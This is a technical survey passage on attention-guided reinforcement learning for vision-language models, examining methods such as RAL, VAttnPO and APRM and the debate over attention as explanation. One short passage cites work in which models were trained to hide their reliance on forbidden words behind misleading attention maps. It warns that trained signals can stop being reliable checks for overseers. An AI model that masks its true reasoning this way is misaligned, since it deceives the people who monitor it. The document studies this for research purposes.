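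The paper also applies V-STAR only to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Trying it on a second base model would test whether the gains are specific to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and whether layers 11 to 20 are the right ones to reward in other models. Berger and colleagues cite evidence that attention matches the region being described most closely in layers 20 to 28, which shares only layer 20 with V-STAR's range. Qian and colleagues also based their diagnosis on questions from RealWorldQA and MathVista, two of the benchmarks in their evaluation. Anyone applying the method to another model would need to repeat the layer analysis, preferably on questions not used in the final test.

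## Using answer correctness to decide which attention to reinforce

V-STAR can reinforce a rollout for attending to the image even when its answer is wrong. Like V-STAR, two other methods avoid bounding boxes, but they use answer correctness to determine which attention patterns to strengthen. *Reinforced Attention Learning* does this with a loss on the attention weights. VAttnPO uses attention to divide a rollout's advantage among its tokens.

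### Attention as a policy

Reinforced Attention Learning (RAL) trains attention directly, alongside the choice of tokens. It averages the last layer's attention weights over the heads. For each generated token, this gives a distribution over all earlier positions, including the image, the question and the trace so far.

To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, RAL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

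$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Let $p^t_{\text{old}}$ be the attention at token $t$ in the model that sampled the rollout, and $p^t_\theta$ the attention in the current model when it processes the same text. The attention loss is the average over tokens of

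$$\hat A_i\cdot\text{JSD}(p^t_\theta\,\|\,p^t_{\text{old}}),$$

which the trainer multiplies by a weight and adds to the usual GRPO loss. Lowering the loss brings the current pattern closer to the old one if the advantage is positive and drives the two apart if it is negative.

### A loss that starts at zero

The derivative of the divergence with respect to the current weight on position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{JSD}}{\partial p_\theta(i)}=\frac12\ln\frac{2p_\theta(i)}{p_\theta(i)+p_{\text{old}}(i)} .$$

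When the two weights are equal, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. They are equal at the start of every round of training, because the current model has just sampled the rollouts. The attention term therefore has no effect on the first update, and takes effect only if the trainer updates the model again on the same rollouts. *Reinforced Attention Learning* does not state how many updates it makes per batch of rollouts.

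For small changes $\delta_i=p_\theta(i)-p_{\text{old}}(i)$, the divergence is approximately

$$\text{JSD}\approx\frac18\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_{\text{old}}(i)} .$$

In a successful rollout, this term pulls attention back towards its original distribution. Suppose a token in the triangle problem originally put 60% of its attention on the label at corner A and 40% elsewhere, and an update has made the split even. With an advantage of +1.29, the loss pushes attention on the label back towards 60%, but not beyond it. The term works much like a regularizer, a penalty that limits how far training can move the model.

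In a failed rollout, the same split becomes unstable. With an advantage of −0.77, the loss pushes attention further from the label because the previous update happened to move it that way. If that update had instead raised the weight on the label to 70%, the loss would have pushed it even higher. The wrong answer causes the loss to change attention, but the direction depends on the earlier update.

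RAL also doesn't directly transfer attention from one rollout to another. It compares each rollout's attention with that rollout's own old pattern, so a successful rollout can affect attention in a failed one only through the parameters they share.

An and colleagues use the same kind of divergence in *NAS-PO*, but only for rollouts with positive advantage. They exclude the other rollouts because one can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model misread the image, reasoned badly or got the format wrong. In the triangle example, RAL would push the contradictory rollout's attention away from the pattern that produced its correct readings, whereas *NAS-PO* would leave that pattern alone.

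*NAS-PO* also separates how much attention the image gets from where in the image it falls. If a token gives the image 20% of its attention and half of that goes to one label, the label's weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The loss compares the image's share of attention on every token, but compares how that share is split among labels only on tokens that give the image enough attention. An and colleagues report relative gains over GRPO of 7.08% at 8 billion parameters and 7.21% at 32 billion, averaged over seven benchmarks. This loss also starts at zero in each round, so some of the gain may come from the method's other component, which scales each rollout's advantage by its use of the image.

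### Results of Reinforced Attention Learning

The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its image encoder frozen. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 165,000 examples with reasoning traces, then trained it on 51,200 questions with eight rollouts each. This second phase took about 120 hours on eight Nvidia H100s. The table gives some of the results, including those for RAL-zero, a variant that answers without a trace:

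| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | RAL | RAL-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 | 82.7 |
| VizWiz (everyday photographs) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 56.3 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| NExT-QA (video) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
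| VideoMMMU | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

RAL beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on all seven video benchmarks except VideoMMMU. The scores on V* and ChartQA both rose by 4.7 points, although the paper's text gives the gains as 5.8 and 2.8.

Much of RAL's lead over GRPO arises because GRPO scored below the original model on six of the eight image benchmarks. On VizWiz, RAL scored 3.8 points above GRPO but only 0.5 above the original model. A term that limits drift would be expected to prevent such losses, but preventing them cannot fully explain RAL's lead, because RAL also beat the original model on all eight benchmarks.

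A stronger penalty on drift in the output probabilities or a lower learning rate might have achieved something similar, but the paper tests neither. It also doesn't include a control with shuffled targets, which would show whether the content of the old attention patterns matters.

RAL's advantage over GRPO on V* grew with image resolution, from 1.6 points with at most 512 visual tokens to 6.3 points with 2,048. This fits the claim that RAL helps a model find small details in a large input, since higher-resolution images show finer detail and give the model more visual tokens to search.

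These results provide little evidence on whether attention guidance reduces hallucination without lowering reasoning accuracy. The paper reports no results on POPE, HallusionBench or any benchmark devoted to mathematics. On the two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning, RAL gained a point on MMMU-Pro and lost 1.1 on VideoMMMU.

### Training without a trace

RAL-zero removes the reasoning trace from both the fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning, so the attention loss acts only on the answer. It beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. It also beat full RAL on four of them, including NExT-QA, where it led by 2.1 points.

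The researchers conclude that training attention can improve visual understanding even without written reasoning. But they do not report results for GRPO trained without written reasoning. Some of these tasks may be easier to answer directly, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with their base models suggests. If so, removing the written reasoning could produce much of the gain without any attention loss.

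### Copying a larger model's attention

Attention distillation replaces the old attention pattern with one from a stronger model. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a response, and the teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, processes the same image and text. At each token, the trainer adds the divergence between their attention distributions to the usual distillation loss on output probabilities. The attention loss doesn't depend on the advantage, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's attention whether or not the student's answer is correct.

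Because the two models attend differently from the start, this loss has a gradient on the first update. The loss can also teach the student an attention pattern it would never have produced on its own. Compared with distilling output probabilities alone, attention distillation raised V* from 68.1 to 72.3 and NExT-QA from 70.9 to 75.3. It improved seven of the eight image benchmarks and five of the seven video benchmarks, and tied on the other two video benchmarks.

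The image results need some caution because attention distillation and RAL-zero have exactly the same scores on V*, MMMU-Pro, MuirBench and CVBench. This could be coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the teacher need not be a larger model. In this text-only method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives a verified solution to the problem. The teacher processes the student's own trace, and the student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities and attention.

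The teacher can attend to the solution, which the student doesn't have, so the trainer removes the weight on the solution and rescales the rest. If the teacher puts 50% of its attention on the solution, 30% on the question and 20% on the trace, the student's target is 60% on the question and 40% on the trace. The target still reflects the solution, because the teacher had access to it when computing the other weights.

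Adding attention to word probabilities raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four mathematics competitions from 49.45% to 55.42%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, using word probabilities alone lowered accuracy from 46.80% to 42.36%, while adding attention raised it to 50.76%. These gains are large, but they concern attention to text, not images.

### VAttnPO's reference attention

Zheng and colleagues also use the correct answer to decide where a model should attend, this time in an image. Their training questions are all multiple choice. For each, they give the model the image, the question and the correct option letter, formatted as an answer. They record attention at a layer slightly past the middle of the network while the model processes the answer, average it over the heads and answer tokens, and rescale it so that the weights on the image sum to one. The result is the reference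 $P$.

The method doesn't require anyone to mark where the evidence is in the image. It assumes that a model given the right answer will attend to the part of the image that supports it. That assumption may fail when the model doesn't understand why the answer is right. For example, a model given option B as the answer to the triangle problem may still not attend to the two labels.

Each token of a rollout then gets a similarity score between 0 and 1,

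$$s_{i,t}=1-\frac{\text{JSD}(Q_{i,t}\,\|\,P)}{\ln 2},$$

where $Q_{i,t}$ is that token's attention over the image, rescaled in the same way. Subtracting the rollout's average similarity gives $r_{i,t}$, which is positive for tokens that match the reference better than the rest of the rollout does. A response that resembles the reference throughout therefore gains nothing over one that resembles it nowhere.

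The trainer multiplies $r_{i,t}$ by a position weight that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.05 at the first token to 1.95 at the last. This usually makes the positive and negative totals unequal, so the trainer shrinks the larger one until they cancel. The balanced score $d_{i,t}$ is the correction to the rollout's advantage.

### Four tokens

Suppose a response to the triangle problem has just four tokens, "40", "60", "so" and "80", with similarities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.5. The last two columns apply the correction to an advantage of +1.29, for a correct rollout, and to −0.77, in case the same similarities occurred in a wrong one:

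| Token | $r$ | Position weight | Weighted score | Correction $d$ | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | +0.1 | 0.05 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +1.295 | −0.765 |
| "60" | +0.1 | 0.43 | +0.043 | +0.043 | +1.333 | −0.727 |
| "so" | −0.3 | 1.57 | −0.472 | −0.243 | +1.047 | −1.013 |
| "80" | +0.1 | 1.95 | +0.195 | +0.195 | +1.485 | −0.575 |

The positive weighted scores add up to 0.243 and the negative score is −0.472, so the trainer shrinks it to −0.243. The corrections now sum to zero, and the average advantage stays at +1.29 or −0.77.

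Tokens that match the reference receive more credit in the correct rollout and less blame in the wrong one. Other methods instead multiply the advantage by a weight. If such a method gave "80" a weight of 1.5, the token's advantage in the wrong rollout would change from −0.77 to −1.16, which would penalize it more for attending to the right place.

*From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that weighting tokens by how visual they are gives a correct observation an extra penalty whenever the reasoning after it fails. To address this, it makes the weights depend on whether the response's advantage is positive or negative. Applying this change to GSPO, a relative of GRPO, raised the average score over six benchmarks by 1.86 to 2.39 points in three models.

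The position weights also limit how much VAttnPO can improve perception. "40", "60" and "80" match the reference equally well, but "80" receives about 40 times as much correction as "40". A reasoning model usually reads the image near the start of its trace, where the weights are smallest. A misreading there would keep almost the same advantage as under GRPO, even if the model attended to the wrong place. Swapped labels could also go uncorrected, as they can with box targets.

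A large enough correction can reverse the sign of a token's advantage. With eight rollouts and a reward of 1 or 0, the smallest nonzero advantage is 0.38 in magnitude, so the corrections in the example are far too small to do this. But when every rollout in a group has the same reward, the advantage is zero and only the corrections remain. The training setup resamples such groups up to three times, which should make them less common.

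### Does resemblance to the reference mean anything?

Before training any model, Zheng and colleagues tested the attention signal on 200 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only some of the time. This gave them 771 correct and 658 incorrect responses.

They marked the fifth of the image with the highest reference attention and ranked the tokens in each trace by how much attention the model gave that region just before writing them. They then hid the top 15% of tokens from the rest of the response and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. Hiding these tokens lowered that probability more than hiding the same number of low-ranked tokens, random tokens, or tokens at similar positions. The differences were large, between 0.85 and 1.01 standard deviations.

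The comparison at similar positions is the most useful, since it rules out the possibility that top-ranked tokens matter only because they come late in the trace. It shows that what a model writes while attending to the reference region strongly influences its answer. But the effect appeared in both correct and incorrect responses, so influential tokens may be true or false.

The researchers also found that, on average, attention was further from the reference in incorrect responses than in correct ones. When they shuffled the reference's positions in the image, this difference almost disappeared, so it depends on where attention falls and not just on how concentrated the attention is.

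The difference is small, however. Over roughly the last fifth of a response, the average gap in divergence was 0.011, out of a maximum of 0.69. That is equivalent to a gap of 0.016 in similarity, while the researchers use 0.14 as the typical distance between a token's similarity and the average for its response.

Part of that gap may arise because the reference comes from the model processing the correct option letter, and a correct response ends by writing that same letter. The model's attention at that point would resemble the reference even if its earlier reasoning had ignored the image. The gap was in fact largest at the final token, where the position weight is also greatest. Excluding the answer tokens from the comparison would show how much of the gap remains in the reasoning trace.

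### Results of VAttnPO

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B for 400 steps on 168,460 questions, about 62% of them on video. The GRPO model had the same data, reward and settings:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO | VAttnPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 81.15 | 83.25 | 87.43 |
| HRBench 4K (high-resolution images) | 77.38 | 77.50 | 80.62 |
| MMVP | 80.00 | 81.00 | 82.33 |
| MMMU-Pro | 52.95 | 54.28 | 55.95 |
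| MuirBench (several images) | 60.35 | 61.54 | 65.62 |
| BLINK | 67.18 | 68.23 | 69.07 |
| Average of the six above | 69.84 | 70.97 | 73.50 |
| POPE | 87.77 | 88.21 | 88.67 |
| HallusionBench | 70.87 | 71.61 | 73.82 |

VAttnPO beat GRPO on every benchmark in the paper, including others on charts, documents, counting and video. Unlike RAL, it also has results for hallucination, with scores rising by 0.46 points on POPE and 2.21 on HallusionBench. The HallusionBench gain is not much larger than the standard error of about 1.6 points that Berger and colleagues give for a single score. Ordinary distillation of output probabilities from another model scored 73.29 on HallusionBench, only half a point below VAttnPO.

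Reasoning accuracy also did not fall in the paper's limited tests. The score on MMMU-Pro rose by 1.67 points, but none of the benchmarks is devoted to mathematics. The main experiments used one random seed.

The gains were much smaller with other models and data. On the same six benchmarks, VAttnPO outscored GRPO by 0.91 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.56 with InternVL3-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on images alone, VAttnPO led by 0.88 points. The pilot had found a weaker link between the attention signal and correct answers in the two other models. At the layer used in training, the difference in the signal between incorrect and correct responses was less than half as large as in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the confidence intervals included zero. This weaker link may explain the smaller gains, but that is hard to establish with only three models.

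### Controls on the reference and the credit

Zheng and colleagues test their method's components more thoroughly than most work on attention guidance. Each version below changes one part and keeps the rest of the training the same:

| Version | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| VAttnPO | 73.50 |
| No position weights | 72.35 |
| Position weights shuffled among tokens | 72.19 |
| Balancing by subtracting the mean | 71.35 |
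| GRPO | 70.97 |
| Credit shuffled among tokens | 70.86 |
| Position weights without visual similarity | 70.84 |
| No balancing | 70.84 |
| Reference with shuffled image positions | 70.46 |
| Reference from a wrong answer | 68.92 |

Training with the reference from a wrong answer left the model worse than before any training, even though that reference has the same form as the one from a correct answer and comes from the same model. Shuffling the reference removes the gain over GRPO. Both results support the claim that it matters where the reference attention falls. Shuffling the credit among tokens also removes the gain, so the benefit doesn't come just from making advantages vary within a response.

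The results for balancing are harder to understand. Subtracting the mean loses 2.15 of the 2.53 points gained over GRPO, even though it also makes the corrections sum to zero and differs from the full method only in how it spreads the adjustment. Leaving out the position weights, which makes balancing unnecessary, lowers the gain by only 1.15 points. Runs with other random seeds would help show whether this ordering holds.

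For these versions, the paper reports only the six-benchmark averages and their components, not results on the hallucination tests POPE and HallusionBench. The controls therefore show that the reference matters for accuracy on visual questions, but not that it caused the improvement on hallucination tests.

This kind of credit can also come from sources other than attention. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, alter the visual input, measure how each token responds, and divide a fixed amount of credit accordingly. This measures dependence on the image more directly than attention does, but a token can depend on the image and still misdescribe it.

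### Credit for planning and anchor tokens in text

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find important steps in text-only reasoning traces. It divides attention heads into those that mostly attend to nearby tokens and those that attend to tokens much further back, then uses the two groups to identify two kinds of token.

Planning tokens begin a new phrase or step. At these points, the local heads briefly attend to tokens further back before returning to their immediate neighbours. Anchor tokens keep receiving attention from later tokens. The researchers find them by averaging the attention that each token receives, through the long-range heads, from tokens between 10 and 100 positions later. In the triangle problem, a reading such as "40" could be an anchor if the subtraction later refers to it.

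To check that anchors affect what the model generates next, they replaced single tokens with alternatives the model gave a high probability and let it continue. In 87% of trials, changing a token with a high anchor score altered the continuation more than changing one with a low score.

Their training method multiplies the advantage by 1.5 at the selected tokens. Sometimes an anchor follows almost automatically from the words before it, and the method then gives part of the extra credit to the planning token that introduced it. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base:

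| Tokens with extra credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4% |
| Random | 39.6% |
| High entropy | 40.1% |
| Planning | 41.3% |
| Anchor | 42.1% |
| Planning and anchor, combined | 43.2% |
| Lowest 40% by the combined measure | 32.5% |
| All | 39.8% |

Giving every token extra credit barely helps, so larger updates can't explain the gain. Giving it to randomly chosen tokens doesn't help either, and giving it to the lowest-scoring tokens lowers performance by almost 7 points. These controls are good evidence that the attention measures identify steps where credit matters.

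Li and colleagues do not treat attention as a complete explanation of the model's reasoning, and they say their method doesn't judge whether a step is correct. This would be a serious limitation for an image question. If a rollout with a correct answer swaps the labels and refers back to "angle A is 60°" throughout, the false reading could count as an anchor, which would raise its advantage from +1.29 to about +1.94.

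### A judge of hidden states and attention

The Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) directly scores the internal computation of the model being trained. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) developed it for text-only mathematics in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*. APRM has about 46 million parameters and takes two inputs from the model being trained: the final layer's hidden states, which are the vectors that represent each token just before the model predicts the next, and the attention weights, averaged over heads and several late layers.

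The judge first combines each token's hidden state with those of the tokens it attends to. It then pools the tokens into 64 groups, called concepts, and uses the attention weights to link the groups in a graph. A small graph network computes a single score for the rollout from these groups.

To train the judge, the researchers sample several responses to each question and pair correct ones with incorrect ones. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of a pair, the main loss is

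$$\max\big(0,\ 0.2-(s^+-s^-)\big),$$

which is zero once the correct response leads by at least 0.2. A second loss takes a correct response, corrupts its attention weights by dropping, rearranging or adding noise to them, and teaches the judge to give the original a higher score.

During reinforcement learning, the trainer subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, multiplies the difference by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds the result to the advantage. With $\beta=0.3$, the advantage of a correct rollout that scores 0.5 above average would rise from +1.29 to +1.44. The adjustment applies only when the group contains both right and wrong answers, which avoids V-STAR's problem with groups in which every rollout fails. The researchers also retrain the judge periodically, because the policy's internal patterns change during training.

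Despite having "process" in its name, the method gives each rollout a single score and takes its labels only from final answers, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counts as a positive example. Some evidence suggests that the judge still learns more than correctness. Among correct responses, its scores correlated with another language model's ratings of reasoning quality (0.40 in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.36 in the one with 4 billion) but had almost no correlation with length.

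### What attention adds to the judge

Han and colleagues argue for using internal signals because different attention patterns can produce identical text. Attention computes a weighted average, and different weights can give the same result. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They prove that such cases exist whenever the sequence is long enough relative to the dimension of the value vectors.

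This shows that text alone does not determine the attention weights, but it does not show that the lost information is useful. In the example, nothing the model computes after the average can depend on which set of weights produced it, so rewarding one set over the other would not improve the model's computation.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the judge ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 78.55% of the time, and shuffling the attention weights lowered this to 62.54%. But the judge had been trained on corrupted attention, including rearranged weights, which partly explains this sensitivity. Without that part of the training, accuracy was 76.43%, and shuffling lowered it only to 76.16%. The judge could evidently do almost as well while ignoring how the attention was arranged.

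A comparison with Qwen3.5-2B gives stronger support for attention. The full judge ranked 91.93% of mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 84.39% for a judge of nearly the same size that used only hidden states. Without the graph network alone, the full judge still ranked 90.95% correctly, so most of the improvement came from using attention to pool the tokens.

The effect on the trained models was modest. In the table, average accuracy is the share of eight sampled answers that were correct, and "solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight. Both are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

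| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO | 33.36% | 52.62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO with APRM | 34.80% | 55.97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 45.46% | 61.68% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO with APRM | 45.70% | 65.06% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DAPO | 56.47% | 69.71% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DAPO with APRM | 57.81% | 74.49% |

The judge mainly increased the number of problems that a model could solve at least once. About half of that gain in the two GRPO comparisons comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so two more solved problems add 6.67 points. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model brought average accuracy on AIME and AMC back to exactly the level of plain GRPO.

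*Right Makes Might (2026)* supervises hidden states without a separate judge. It rewards correct rollouts for having similar hidden states at a particular position, so that different lines of reasoning converge before the answer. It also cites earlier work in which a linear model predicted the reward from hidden states nearly as well as a full reward model did. This is consistent with the fairly high accuracy of the judge that used only hidden states.

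For image questions, this kind of supervision would need labels for whether the visual statements are true. Without them, rewarding similarity among rollouts with correct answers would also make the hidden states of accurate rollouts more similar to those of rollouts that swap the triangle's labels.

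## Why more attention to the image may not mean better use of it

Attention guidance can reduce hallucination only if the attention weights reflect what information a model uses from its input. Researchers were already disputing that link in text models in 2019.

### Attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that process the words of a text in order with a recurrent network, then average the network's outputs using attention weights. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the words with the most attention should also matter most by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

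Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match a word's effect on the prediction, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and a gradient-based measure of its effect averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but another set of weights that favoured "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged.

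The correlation rose to about 0.65 when the network did not mix information between words before averaging them. An image encoder does mix information between patches. In the triangle problem, a visual token from the blank margin could carry information about the label at corner A, so a model might use the label without attending to the patch that contains it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each example, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Nor does the existence of a second explanation make the first one false. For a fairer test, they trained whole models to copy an original model's predictions while attending differently, using the loss

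$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

Here $\hat y$ stands for predictions and $\alpha$ for attention, while $a$ is the new model and $b$ is the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities.

On movie reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Yet the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns was 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. This network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, even though the full model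 could score as well without them.

Both sides therefore found that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, at least in simple text classifiers, but it is unclear how far this extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. But *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the new model repeat the original's mistakes also pushes it towards similar attention, so the method may miss other attention patterns.

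*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) is closer to attention guidance because it deliberately trained the attention weights. The resulting models gave little attention to a set of forbidden words but still relied on them. People also found the attention maps more believable. More generally, a signal used as a training target may become a less reliable independent check for people overseeing a model.

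The sign of this failure is that attention to the evidence rises during training, but hiding the evidence affects the answers no more than before. EASE did better on this test, since masking the boxed regions lowered its accuracy more than it lowered DAPO's.

### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention inside and outside human-drawn boxes around the evidence for each question, layer by layer. In the deeper layers, image patches inside the boxes received much more attention than those outside, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one case, the model attended to the correct region but wrongly connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training text.

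They describe these models as seeing the evidence without believing it, but a model can also attend to a label and misread it. The result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that correct answers have a higher $\Gamma$, because the evidence can receive more than its proportional share of attention for both correct and incorrect answers and still receive less when the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues then used the attention to edit the image. They averaged the layers that best picked out the evidence, smoothed the result into a mask, and darkened the rest of the picture:

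$$\text{new pixel}=(0.5+0.5\,e)\times\text{old pixel},$$

where $e$ is high in attended areas and low elsewhere. With the edited image, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models and four tests of reading documents, receipts, infographics and text in scenes. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence changed accuracy by less than a point.

This suggests that attention contains useful information about where to look. It does not prove that the models had already extracted the evidence and failed to use it, because the image encoder received a clearer picture the second time. Four of the models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL instead of their own, but the four that used their own still gained about 5.5 points.

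Attention to the evidence is worth measuring separately for right and wrong answers before training with bounding boxes. If it is already high when the model is wrong, attention guidance has little to correct. During training, the warning sign is attention that keeps moving into the boxes on questions the model still gets wrong.

### Patches that absorb attention

Some of the attention the image receives seems to have almost no effect. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image patches that receive heavy attention whatever word the model is processing. They call these patches visual attention sinks, after similar tokens in language models, such as the marker at the start of a text. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches stood out for both "knife" and "cup". Most visual sinks are in the background.

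Sinks have a few extremely large entries in their hidden state $x$, at the same positions as in text sinks. Kang and colleagues identify them with

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k^2}},$$

where $n$ is the length of $x$ and $\mathcal D$ is the set of positions with the large entries. LLaVA-1.5-7B has two such positions. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. Blocking attention from the text to the visual sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably.

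A trainer can correct for sinks by tracking the visual non-sink ratio,

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j\in I\setminus S}a_j}{\sum_{j\in I}a_j},$$

where $I$ is the set of visual tokens, $S$ the sinks and $a_j$ the attention weight on token $j$. If the image's attention share rises while $r$ falls, sinks are absorbing much of the increase.

Kang and colleagues also showed that some of this attention can be put to use without any training. In heads with a high non-sink ratio, they moved 60% of the weight on sinks (including text sinks) to the other visual tokens, in proportion to those tokens' existing weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%, and the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. The other five models also improved on both measures.

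Their results on MMHal-Bench look less reliable because average grades rose by about 70% or more in every model, while the share of hallucinated replies fell by only 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

The choice of heads was essential. Redistributing attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to generate responses, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. Too much attention guidance during training can also do harm, though less severely.

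### Meeting a reward by looking anywhere

The arithmetic of attention shows why a reward for the image's total share is so loose. If $s$ is the share for one generated token, the weighted average that an attention head computes is

$$s\,\bar v_{\text{image}}+(1-s)\,\bar v_{\text{text}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{image}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{text}}$ are the averages over the visual and text tokens separately. Raising $s$ gives the visual average more influence but need not change what is in it. If that average mostly reflects the wrong corner of the triangle, the head now passes on more information about the wrong corner.

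Suppose that as the model writes the size of angle A, 10% of its attention falls on the correct label, 6% on sinks and 4% on the rest of the drawing. It could raise its attention share from 20% to 30% in several ways:

| Where the extra weight goes | Attention share | Non-sink ratio | Label's part of image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 20% | 0.70 | 50% |
| The correct label | 30% | 0.80 | 67% |
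| The blank margin | 30% | 0.80 | 33% |
| Sinks | 30% | 0.47 | 33% |
| All patches, in proportion | 30% | 0.70 | 50% |

A reward for attention share would be the same for the last four rows. The non-sink ratio detects attention to sinks, but only a measure of where attention falls can detect attention to the margin.

V-STAR's filter makes it harder for a model to earn the reward by attending to just one or two patches, but attention spread over the margin could still pass. The attention reward in *Faithful-MR1* is harder to satisfy with sinks, because it compares attention from words that depend on the image with attention from words that don't. If a sink took an extra 3% of every word's attention, the ratio could fall from 2.4 (0.12 to 0.05) to about 1.9 (0.15 to 0.08). Extra attention to the margin would still count if it came mainly from the words that depend on the image.

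Training combines these rewards with a reward for correct answers. Attending to the margin should not help a model answer correctly, so the answer reward may eventually favour better attention patterns. But then the model learns where to attend only from the answer reward, which has no effect in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

### The earlier episode with HINT and SCR

Guiding a model towards the right image regions can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to those regions. This happened in visual question answering with earlier models, which gave short answers without a reasoning trace and often guessed from the wording of the question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset tests for such guessing by making different answers common in the training and test sets.

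Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, tried to prevent guessing by training models to rely on image regions that people's annotations marked as relevant. *Taking a HINT* (2019) shows examples in which the trained model looks at more appropriate regions, in two cases while still answering wrongly. Both methods train gradients, not attention weights. If $v_i$ is the feature vector of region $i$, the sensitivity of answer $a$ to that region is

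$$S(a,i)=\sum_k\frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{i,k}} .$$

HINT penalizes a model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalizes a model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with irrelevant and random regions as targets. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set, averaged over five runs:

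| Target regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, from human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the targets were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra losses worked as regularizers, keeping the models from fitting the common training answers so closely, which helped when the test set had different common answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%.

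To test this explanation, they penalized the model for giving a high score to any answer, right or wrong. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data, with no regions, gave 48.9%.

Models trained with relevant regions based more of their correct answers on those regions than the other versions did. Even so, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. The slight increase in reliance on relevant regions did not improve accuracy.

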